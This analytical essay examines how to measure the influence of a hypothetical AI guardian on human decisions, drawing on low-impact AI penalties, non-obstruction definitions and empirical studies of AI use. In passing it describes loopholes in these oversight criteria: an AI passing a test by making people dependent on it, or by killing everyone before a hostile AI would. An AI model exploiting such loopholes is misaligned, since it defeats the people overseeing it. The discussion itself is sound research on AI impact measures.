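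By contrast, an AI assistant's mere availability seems to have had little effect on the people who didn't use it in one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Of the participants who had the assistant, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 12% (37 people) said they had not used it. Later declines in performance and persistence were concentrated among those who had used it to get answers. But the 37 had chosen not to use it, and they may have been people who would have persisted anyway.

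Workplace studies can miss the effect if their analysis assumes that access to an AI changes nothing for people who don't use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) examined an AI tool for customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba. Not everybody with access used the tool, so the researchers estimated the effect of use with a standard method that relies on this assumption. The method compares staff who had access with staff who did not, and attributes the whole difference to those who used the tool, which rules out a presence effect. The paper also cites Dell'Acqua's 2022 finding that workers often put in less effort as their AI tools get better. That is close to moral hazard, but those workers were using the tools.

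### Being watched or predicted

A guardian that prevents catastrophes would probably have to observe much of what people do. Goergen and colleagues provide a rough measure of how observation by an AI changes behaviour, because one of their studies included people whom nobody was assessing. Participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a 7-point scale. The average rating was 5.42 among those with no assessor, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI.

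The AI's effect is therefore 0.43 points relative to no assessment, but only 0.25 relative to a human assessor. If an employer wanted applicants with a score above 6, 27% of the participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. In another of the studies, telling participants that a human would make the final decision after an AI had assessed them reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

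People may also change their behaviour to teach an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money.

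*Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a summary by the researchers' university, WashU, reports that the change persisted after the researchers told participants that their answers were no longer training anything. If a guardian learned from how people vote, some members might vote partly to teach it what the country values. If that habit lasted, switching the guardian off the night before a vote would not restore the votes they would have cast had it never existed.

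It is unclear why participants did this. Kool, a co-author of the study, suggested that they may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the AI's future behaviour. But *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool) reported an earlier pair of experiments in which people gave up money to train an AI even if they would never meet it. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reported three further experiments in which people training an AI apparently rejected unfair offers by intuition. This fits Kool's suggestion better than it fits a deliberate plan to shape the AI.

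Being predicted can change a decision even if the prediction stays secret. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, by Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado, reports four studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment. Participants could take both Box A and Box B or only Box B. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. Their choice could not change what was in Box B, so taking both boxes would always pay $1 more.

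In the first study, 41% of participants in the AI group took only Box B, compared with 26% of those who believed that a random wheel had decided its contents. In the second, the figures were 45% without any interaction with the AI, 42% after a short chat with it, and 15.3% in both random control groups. Across the two studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The AI gave no advice and revealed its prediction only afterwards.

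There was in fact no prediction, because the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance. Naito and Shirado think that many participants took their own choice as a sign of what the AI must have predicted. Someone who reasons this way and thinks the AI is right with probability p expects 3p dollars from taking Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both boxes, so taking Box B alone is better only if p is above two thirds. But participants thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and those who took Box B alone were about as confident in it as those who took both, so confidence in the AI doesn't explain the choice by itself. A few participants reasoned differently and said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict, which is another way a silent AI can affect a decision.

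Repeated failures weakened the effect but did not end it. In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For about half of them, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share who left the dollar behind fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last. That is twice the 15.3% in the second study's random groups, although the fourth study had no random group of its own for a direct comparison. As more people took both boxes, the AI's fixed prediction came true more often, so it would have seemed to be improving to someone who looked only at its record.

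Predictions by a human expert can also have this effect. In the third study, 303 people read about imaginary situations. In one, a company had already made its hiring decision by predicting whether they would look elsewhere, and they had to decide whether to attend an interview with a second company. People passed up the extra option in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with a prediction by an AI and 36.6% with one by a human expert. A guardian would probably resemble a respected expert more than an unfamiliar computer program.

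The sums in these experiments were small. Naito and Shirado's participants gave up one dollar, and WashU puts the splits in the training experiments at $1 to $6, with about 200 to 300 people in each. People might think harder when more is at stake, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) offers some evidence on this. Paying people according to their answers made them more willing to admit ignorance, with or without AI advice. But even when paid, people with AI advice admitted it less than people normally did without advice. Payment also made them more accurate and more likely to override the advice. A vote on a health programme matters far more than any of these payments, but a single member seldom decides the result, so it is hard to know whether she would think harder than the participants did.

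A guardian would also have real abilities, which the AI in the box experiment lacked. If a predictor were right 95% of the time, people who took only Box B would average $2.85 and people who took both would average $1.15. After twenty years, everybody would have seen that people who left the dollar behind earned more. Naito and Shirado expect that an AI with proven accuracy might have a stronger or more lasting effect than theirs, but they have not tested one.

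## Comparing with a world that has no AI

If nobody had built the guardian, nobody could expect it to act, draw conclusions from its silence or count on it for rescue, so there would be no presence effects. This makes a world without the guardian the obvious baseline for measuring them, and several proposals for limiting an AI's influence start from it. But "without the guardian" can mean at least three things, and they give very different results for the parliament's vote.

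### Three ways to remove the guardian

In the first version, nobody ever built the guardian, so the country never came to rely on it.

In the second, the guardian's operators switch it off the night before the vote, after twenty years in which the country did rely on it. This baseline therefore still contains some of the guardian's influence. (A guardian that stays on but does nothing is a different baseline again.)

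In the third, the guardian is absent for one person while everybody else keeps it. This works well for a film recommender, since the rest of the world hardly changes when one customer cancels her subscription, but badly for a guardian that protects every member of parliament at once by stopping a pandemic. An auditor can imagine taking away little from one member except her knowledge that the guardian exists. That member would then attribute the twenty quiet years to luck, and if every member did that, the chance of renewal would be 70%.

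The effect of changing one member's beliefs is tiny. Suppose 101 members vote independently and are equally likely to support renewal. To give the actual 30% chance of renewal, each must support it with a probability of about 47.4%. For a 70% chance, the figure is 52.6%. One member's vote decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 7% of the time. If she alone did not know about the guardian, the chance of renewal would rise by:

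(0.526 − 0.474) × 0.07 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

| Version of "no guardian" | Chance of renewal | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built it | 80% | −50 |
| Operators switched it off the night before | 95% | −65 |
| One member does not know about it | 30.4% | −0.4 |

An auditor who checked the members one at a time would find 101 shifts of 0.4 points each, all well within a ten-point limit. But making the same change in every member at once moves the vote by 40 points.

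### Removing one agent from a team

Machine-learning researchers use a similar comparison to work out how much each program in a team contributes. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, define an agent's "wonderful life utility" as:

WLU = G(actual history) − G(history with the agent's effects set to zero)

Here G measures how well the whole system does. The difference resembles the change that would have resulted if the agent "had never existed". The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would be like without him.

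In one of their test problems, each agent picks one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x guests is worth a constant times x × e^(−x/c), so the bar can be too empty or too full. If c is 10 and the constant is 1, a night with 15 guests is worth 3.35 and a night with 14 is worth 3.45. The fifteenth guest's wonderful life utility is about −0.1, because the night would have been slightly better without him.

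This calculation leaves the other 14 guests where they were, although some of them might have chosen differently if he had never existed. Wolpert and Tumer consider it a strength that nobody has to work out how the system would really have developed. Skipping that step makes sense for training software, but it would hide a guardian's presence effects. Setting the guardian's acts to zero while leaving the members' beliefs alone gives a 30% chance of renewal and no shift. The full definition also sets to zero everything the agent affects, which for the guardian would include the votes, so there would be nothing left to compare.

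Teams of language models raise the same difficulty. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models in which a "Thinker" writes reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer. They define the Thinker's contribution as the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. They define no such contribution for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

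*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that if later agents read an agent's messages, deleting the agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of any particular message. Running more trials does not remove the difference. Chen, Sun and colleagues treat this difference as a bias because they want to reward good messages, but an auditor studying a silent guardian wants to measure the value of its presence.

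### A signal that can fail

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to build the comparison into an AI's own goal. Their AI has an ordinary task, such as filtering spam, and maximizes:

U = u − μR

In this formula, u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. Because u has an upper limit that the AI can get close to fairly easily, the AI never has much to gain from a large impact.

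Defining R requires a world without the AI that has some real chance of occurring. The switch-on signal therefore travels along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI estimates how the future would go in each case.

The two futures will always differ in the positions of atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare them by a long list of rough measurements. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think the list would need millions or even billions of entries, so that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. It must leave out anything too closely tied to the switch itself, such as the AI's own electricity use. If V_w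 is the list of values in world w, one version of the penalty is:

R = the largest value, over all worlds w, of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

Suppose the parliament's vote were the only entry, and a failed start left the country permanently without a guardian. Renewal would have a probability of 0.3 given X and 0.8 given ¬X, so R would be 0.5. If u ran from 0 to 1 and μ were 10, the penalty would be 5, five times the most the guardian could gain from its task.

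Taking the largest difference can understate influence when the list is longer. Suppose the list also records which of a thousand equally likely weather patterns occurs, and the guardian has no effect on the weather. Each combination of vote and weather then has a thousandth of that vote's probability, so R falls to 0.0005, although the guardian affects the vote as much as before. Half the sum of all the differences would still be 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could also work, and something like this sum seems necessary.

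They use probabilities because trivial acts can have large consequences. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly because of that he votes for a different candidate and decides the election. They don't want this to count as a high impact, since many small things could have swung such a close vote. Nobody could have predicted the effect, so the candidates' chances beforehand are about the same with the AI as without it, and the breakfast adds almost nothing to R.

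The guardian's effect on the programme is the reverse of this. No single act causes it, but anyone who knows how the members think could predict it.

A low-impact AI would also be a poor guardian. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. An AI with their penalty would not aim the laser, because a rescued Earth is very different from one that the asteroid hits. They suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one of the two coordinates needed to aim the laser and considers only worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. This stops working if the AIs can observe that both are on, and a guardian has to observe the world to do its job.

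### Trying again, and hiding the switch

If the signal failed, people might not stay without an AI for long. Armstrong and Levinstein admit in a footnote that people would start to doubt their probability estimates after such an unlikely failure, and would probably try turning the AI on again. ¬X would then be a world where the guardian started on Tuesday instead of Monday. Twenty years later the two histories could be much alike, and R could be close to zero however much the guardian had changed the world.

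Armstrong's proposed fix is to add another point of failure. The signal first passes a gate Y, which blocks it 1% of the time, and then the gate X, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People can't tell which gate was responsible. If ε is one in a million, the probabilities are:

Y blocks the signal: 0.01

Y lets it through and X blocks it: 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001

After a failure, the chance that X was responsible is only about 1 in 10,000. People would therefore assume that the first gate had blocked the signal, which is unlucky but no reason to doubt everything they believe. A 1% risk is also large enough to plan for, so they might commit in advance to not trying again immediately. The AI, however, uses only failures at X as its baseline.

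The fix deals well with people's astonishment, but it relies on their commitment to prevent a second attempt. Keeping such a commitment seems realistic for a few weeks, but not for twenty years when the unused machine could stop the next pandemic.

Armstrong and Levinstein also put their AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is on. Any visible effects then come from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence. Other researchers had proposed boxes for a different purpose, to stop an AI from acting on the world.

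A publicly known guardian can't meet this condition. Once a pandemic began, people would find out whether the guardian was running by seeing whether it stopped the pandemic. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that news of an AI having done anything could spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. In that case, they write, there may be no safe value of μ, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

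Even a perfect box would not help the parliament. If the members believed in the guardian but could never tell whether it was on, they would behave the same way given X as given ¬X, so the chance of renewal would be 30% in both cases and R would be zero. The box would remove the presence effect from the comparison, but members would still be voting down the programme because they believed in the guardian.

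### Doing at least as well for every goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner suggested comparing what people are able to achieve, instead of what they actually do. He calls an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals if people can pursue each of those goals at least as well with the AI on as with it off:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

V_P is the average result people would get if they pursued P as well as they knew how. Turner excludes silly cases such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, which any AI would obstruct.

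If "people" means the parliament as a whole, the silent guardian passes this test. The members can still renew the programme if they want to, but fewer of them want to. One member who strongly favours the programme could reasonably disagree, since her chance of getting it has fallen from 80% to 30%. Turner's model has only one human, so this conflict doesn't come up.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal version that uses shutting the AI down as the baseline. An AI is non-obstructive if people can expect to do at least as well as they would after a shutdown, even if they had different goals and behaved accordingly. Carey and Everitt also point out a loophole, which is that an AI can pass by making itself indispensable. Suppose switching off the guardian would leave the country worse off by 5 in the guardian's first year and by 40 in its twentieth, because of everything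 the country has let lapse. A guardian whose conduct left the country worse off by 30 would fail the test in the first year and pass it in the twentieth. Dependence makes this test easier to pass, even though it raises the guardian's measured influence on the vote from 50 points to 65.

Carey and Everitt close the loophole by adding a condition they call caution, which requires that shutting the AI down not leave people below a neutral level of welfare. A guardian could meet this condition only if the country kept up some defences of its own, which might well include the surveillance programme.

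Joe Collman, another AI researcher, objected that the world without the AI may be a bad standard. People without this AI could still build other powerful tools and mistakenly use them to pursue a narrow goal. Collman's example is a utopia for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. The AI must then leave that goal at least as achievable as it would have been without the AI, even if people would later regret pursuing it. It can't make one goal slightly less achievable in order to make the others much more achievable.

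The guardian's yearly report shows how this could happen. The values below are again invented.

| What people might want | Guardian off | Guardian on and silent | Guardian on and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest possible health budget | 100 | 101 | 99 |
| Good control of local outbreaks | 50 | 50 | 90 |

The strict test forbids the report because the report makes the smallest budget slightly harder to achieve than it would be with the guardian off. The gain of 40 for the other goal doesn't change this result.

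Turner replied that people would usually find reasonable ways to pursue most goals without the AI, so the baseline would not be so lopsided. He also said he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want an AI they can correct, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He suggested allowing a small margin, and Collman agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. If the AI only had to preserve 98% of what people could achieve without it, the guardian could publish its report, since 99 is more than 98.

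This seems a fair answer to Collman's objection as long as the losses are small, but it doesn't help if the world without the AI is terrible. Turner conceded that if a hostile AI were about to destroy humanity anyway, an AI that killed everyone first would count as non-obstructive.

### Which world would it have been?

David Lewis, whose account of influence used small alterations of an event, also gave a general account of counterfactuals. On this account, what would have happened if something had been different is what happens in the possible worlds where it is different and which are otherwise most similar to the actual one. In a 1979 paper, he argued that people normally keep history as it was until shortly before the change, allow a small departure, and then let events follow the laws of nature.

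This works for switching the guardian off last night. For a world where the guardian never started, the smallest departure is something like Armstrong and Levinstein's blocked signal, after which people would try again to start it. A world that stays without the guardian for twenty years therefore needs a lasting reason for its absence, and several are possible.

| Why there was no guardian | Chance of renewal | Shift, in percentage points |
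|---|---|---|
| Its builders ran out of money | 80% | −50 |
| Governments banned such systems after an accident | 88% | −58 |
| A rival company built a similar one first | 32% | −2 |

In the last of these worlds, the guardian doesn't exist but a near copy does. A guardian with a ten-point limit stays within it if that world is the baseline, but exceeds it under the other two. Lewis accepted that similarity is vague and that context usually settles which similarities matter. That is good enough for conversation, but it would let an auditor choose the verdict by choosing the history. The percentages would also be hard to estimate from data once every country has a guardian.

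The world without the guardian may also contain the catastrophe that the guardian prevented. Suppose that, without it, there would have been a 50% chance of a serious pandemic in the past twenty years. The chance of renewal would be 90% after a pandemic and 70% after twenty years without one, which gives the average of 80%. The 10 points between 80% and 70% are the part of the shift that comes from the guardian preventing pandemics.

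A worse catastrophe might leave no parliament to hold a vote. Suppose there was a 10% chance of this, and the 80% chance of renewal applied only if the parliament survived. If the auditor counts a missing parliament as a failure to renew, the baseline falls to 72%. If she leaves out the worlds without a parliament, the baseline stays at 80%, but she excludes the cases in which the guardian mattered most.

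Finally, many of the people whose decisions are in question would not exist in a world without the AI. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on exactly when each child is conceived, and small changes in people's lives alter the timing. Twenty years after a guardian enters service, few people under twenty would have been born in a world without it. The question of how a nineteen-year-old voter would have voted in that world has no answer, because she would not exist there. After eighty years, the same would be true of nearly every member of parliament.

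The non-identity problem is less serious for collective decisions, because a country can have an 80% chance of renewing its programme whoever its members are. It mostly undermines complaints by individuals that the guardian changed their own decisions. Removing the guardian for one person avoids the problem, because she exists either way, but that comparison gave a shift of only 0.4 points.

### Whether the guardian could comply

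Suppose the baseline is the world in which nobody built the guardian, where the chance of renewal is 80%, and the non-interference clause forbids a shift of more than ten points. The chance must then stay between 70% and 90%. The guardian can't comply by keeping silent, which gives a 30% chance, or by publishing its yearly report, which gives 45%. It can't comply by resigning either, because if it announced that it was shutting down for good, the chance would presumably rise to about 95%, as it would if the operators switched it off.

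The guardian could still comply for a single vote by campaigning for the programme until the chance of renewal reached 70%, but this is exactly the sort of conduct that the clause was meant to prevent. The guardian would also have to steer every other decision that people make differently because it exists, from hospital budgets to where families choose to live. A guardian that takes the clause seriously would therefore interfere more than one that ignores it, because it would be steering a whole society towards its own estimate of what would have happened without it.

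Replacing the limit with a penalty such as μR would not solve this. Any part of R that the guardian can't change is the same whatever it does, so only the part it can change affects its choices, and that part rewards it for campaigning.

The comparison makes much more sense before anyone switches the guardian on. The world without it is then one of two real options, and people can still study countries that manage without a guardian. If they knew that building one would cut the programme's chance of renewal from 80% to 30%, they could decide whether the protection was worth it, or fund the programme for twenty years in advance. The 50-point drop would then be a consequence of the builders' decision, and nobody would have to treat it as misconduct by the guardian.

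Armstrong and Levinstein also offer a way to keep the baseline after the launch. Suppose an AI gives stock-market advice, and its owners announce a year later that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. Call this announcement A. They would let the AI change the world in whatever way making A true involves, and penalize only the remaining differences:

R = the largest value, over all worlds w, of | P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A) |

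The AI now has to keep the world similar to one in which its owners got rich by luck. For the guardian, A could be "no pandemic in twenty years". In the baseline, the country then has no guardian and avoids a pandemic by luck, and the chance of renewal is 70%. This removes the 10 points due to the guardian's success, but the remaining 40 are still far over the limit.

This works only if luck is a believable alternative, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that A should not be too unlikely without the AI. If a pandemic has a 3.4% chance of starting each year, the chance of twenty years without one is about 50%. If the yearly risk is 30%, the chance is less than 1 in 1,000. People who had been that lucky might well suspect that something was protecting them, so their votes would be weak evidence of how people decide without a guardian.

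## Estimating the AI-free world once AI is everywhere

The percentages for the parliament's vote are invented. To get real ones, an auditor would have to estimate what people would do without the AI. Researchers usually estimate an effect with a randomized experiment, giving the AI to some people at random, withholding it from others and comparing the two groups. Once nearly everybody uses AI or lives among people who do, the group without it no longer shows a world without AI. Researchers have tried several substitutes, mostly on chatbots and social media feeds. These estimate different versions of "without the AI", and most get less reliable every year.

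### Control groups that live among AI users

An experiment of this kind assumes that a person's result depends on whether she gets the treatment and not on who else gets it. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It is reasonable for a painkiller, since one patient's pill doesn't cure another patient's headache, but it often fails for AI.

Suppose that using AI raises a job applicant's chance of an interview by 5 percentage points, while competition from other applicants who use it lowers her chance by up to 8:

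change in her chance = 5 × (1 if she uses AI, 0 if not) − 8 × (share of other applicants who use it)

If 90% of the others use AI, her chance changes by 5 − 7.2 = −2.2 points if she uses it too and by −7.2 points if she doesn't. An experiment would correctly show that using AI helps her by 5 points, but not that she is 2.2 points worse off than if nobody had AI. A larger sample would only make the 5-point estimate more precise. Such an experiment would also miss nearly all of a guardian's influence. Hiding the guardian from one member of parliament moved the vote by 0.4 points, while hiding it from every member moved it by 40.

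*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes the same criticism of experiments on social media. It adds that studying the effects of feed algorithms may require people who have never been exposed to them, and that there are fewer and fewer such people.

People may also refuse to join the control group. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (METR, 2026). It began a second experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks in the second experiment took 18% less time with AI among developers from the first study (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

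METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have made the most difference. METR expects this problem to get worse as AI improves, although it also attributes part of it to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

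### Extending a trend from before

An auditor can use records from before AI instead of a control group. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Style words that chatbots favour suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kobak and colleagues concluded from this increase that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model.

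The earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), predicted each word's 2024 frequency by extending a straight line through its frequencies in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that a language model had processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. To check that such jumps were unusual, the paper repeated the calculation for earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its prediction by more than one percentage point. The Covid pandemic did produce large jumps, but nearly all were in words about the subject, such as "respiratory", rather than in style words.

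Since then, the estimates have risen sharply. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined nearly 1.2 million full papers and fitted their lines to 2018–2022. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%. If q is the observed share and p the predicted one, then:

share of abstracts processed by a language model ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

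The divisor is needed because 33% of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so only the other 67% could show a change. Using a large set of words instead of one, they estimated that 89% of papers from that month showed signs of a language model.

The extended line estimates how people would write if nobody had built chatbots. But researchers need to know how people write today without a language model if they want to count the papers that one processed. The two are the same only if chatbots haven't changed unassisted writing. Suppose authors have picked up the chatbots' style, so that "these" now appears in 38% of abstracts written without help. The bound then falls from 25% to (0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 19%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may be copying chatbots' words or deliberately avoiding them, and that the extrapolation becomes "more tenuous" with time.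 This is less of a problem for an auditor comparing the present with a world without chatbots, because she would want to count the copying as part of the chatbots' influence.

Extending a pre-AI trend to estimate the AI-free world works only if the trend would have continued without AI. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) tested this method on 398,296 abstracts by predicting word use in years before ChatGPT from still earlier years. For predictions one to four years ahead, the method found a false excess of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points for single words. This is small compared with the real excess for a verb meaning "suggest", which appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts when the trend predicted 5.3%. But Lee's data begin in 2018, so the test could not measure how large the false excess would be after ten or twenty years.

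Statistics gives a minimum. Suppose an auditor fits a straight line to yearly data from the five years before a guardian entered service. If individual years typically miss the line by σ, the standard error of a prediction made d years from the middle of that period is:

standard error = σ × √(1 + 1/5 + d²/10)

The 10 is the sum of the squared distances of the five years from the middle one. If support for programmes like the parliament's usually varies by 3 points around its trend, the errors are:

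| Years since the guardian entered service | Standard error, as a multiple of σ | Standard error if σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4 points |
| 4 | 2.2 | 7 points |
| 10 | 3.9 | 12 points |
| 20 | 7.0 | 21 points |

After twenty years, a shift of 50 points would barely be detectable, so nobody could enforce a ten-point limit. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that without AI the trend would have stayed straight for twenty years, with no war, depression or change in political fashion to alter it.

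### Building a comparison from what AI left alone

Researchers can avoid assuming a straight-line trend by finding a quantity that AI didn't affect and that had previously changed in the same way as the one they are studying. In a synthetic control, they combine several such quantities, weighted so that the combination closely tracks the one being studied before AI arrived. They use the combination's later values to estimate what would have happened without AI.

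Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, applied this to speech, where people can't paste in a chatbot's text. They have since extended the study to 824,634 episodes of unscripted podcasts, some as recent as April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they used a mixture of words that it neither favours nor avoids to predict how often the word would have appeared without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than its mixture predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable rise in the words it favours most.

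The result depends heavily on the period measured. In the last six months of the data, "delve" was 15% below its predicted level in the same podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word after it became known as a sign of AI, and that newer models also use it less. If they are right about the speakers, the drop is also a presence effect, because what these people know about AI led them to avoid the word.

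This method also estimates a world in which nobody built the chatbot, but it works only while some words remain unaffected. If chatbots had made the words in the mixture 10% more common, the real rise in "delve" would be 1.44 × 1.10 − 1 ≈ 58%. If they had made those words 10% less common, the rise would be about 30%. Yakura and colleagues chose words with almost no connection to ChatGPT's preferences, but admit that they can't rule out such interference. They point out that the comparison would still show a difference between words ChatGPT favours and words it doesn't. That difference is enough to show that ChatGPT influenced speech, but an auditor with a numerical limit also needs to know the size of the influence. She would also have to build her mixture from countries without a guardian, and there would be none if the guardian protected the whole world.

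### Taking AI away

On 31 March 2023, the Italian government banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. This gave researchers a sudden removal that the users hadn't chosen. The standard way to analyse such an event is to compare changes:

effect of the ban = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (other countries during the ban − other countries before)

Subtracting the change in other countries removes the effect of anything that affected them all, such as a holiday. *Beyond Code* (2025) used developers in France and Portugal for this comparison. The first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), measured programmers' hourly output on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Some of the recovery may have come from people getting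 round the ban with a VPN or the Tor network, which hide a user's location. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that programmers could still use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, so the ban doesn't show how they would have worked without any AI.

The baseline here is a world where somebody has just switched the AI off. When ChatGPT was banned in March 2023, this was fairly close to a world where nobody had built it, because ChatGPT was only four months old. The same ban today would interrupt habits that people have had years to form, so its effects would be much weaker evidence of how they would work if chatbots had never existed. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers going without language models, covers people who already have such habits.

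A study of colonoscopies suggests how much the two baselines can differ. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

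Doctors examined both groups of patients without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% after they had got used to it. If the rate with AI were 26%, the tool would look helpful compared with switching it off (3.6 points higher) but harmful compared with never having introduced it (2.4 points lower).

The drop may not be entirely due to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The study was also retrospective and didn't assign the tool at random. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since followed doctors with different levels of experience in a prospective trial. Designs like these need a record of how well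 doctors worked before they had AI, which won't exist for doctors who train with it from the start.

### Removing it for one person or for everyone

Researchers usually can't make a technology disappear for everyone, but they can ask people how much its disappearance would be worth to them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, for a four-week deactivation. The researchers said they would carry out a campus-wide deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of a university's students.

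| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | She wants $55 | She wants $47 |
| The student, when the researchers are also paying the other participants to deactivate | She wants $39 | She wants $37 |
| All participants at her university, herself included, as a single choice | She would pay $24 | She would pay $6 |

These are averages. On average, then, the students wanted money to leave TikTok alone and would have paid for everybody to leave together. Asked why they still used the platforms, they most often mentioned fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues express this by separating two values:

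value compared with nobody having it = value compared with being the only one without it + value of being without it while others have it

For TikTok, this gives −24 = 55 + (−79). Being left out therefore costs the average user about $79 over four weeks, if a campus-wide deactivation approximates a world without TikTok. The approximation is rough because students elsewhere would keep their accounts. When the calculation includes students who don't use TikTok, the average amount students would pay to remove it from campus rises from $24 to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

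When asked the same questions about map apps, the students wanted those to go on existing, so they weren't just expressing a dislike of technology. But only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been the ones already tired of TikTok.

The table compares switching a platform off for one person with switching it off for nearly everybody around her. Neither case is a world where nobody built the platform, since the students already have friendships and habits that depend on it. To answer, they also have to imagine campus life without it, which gets harder as fewer of them remember such a time.

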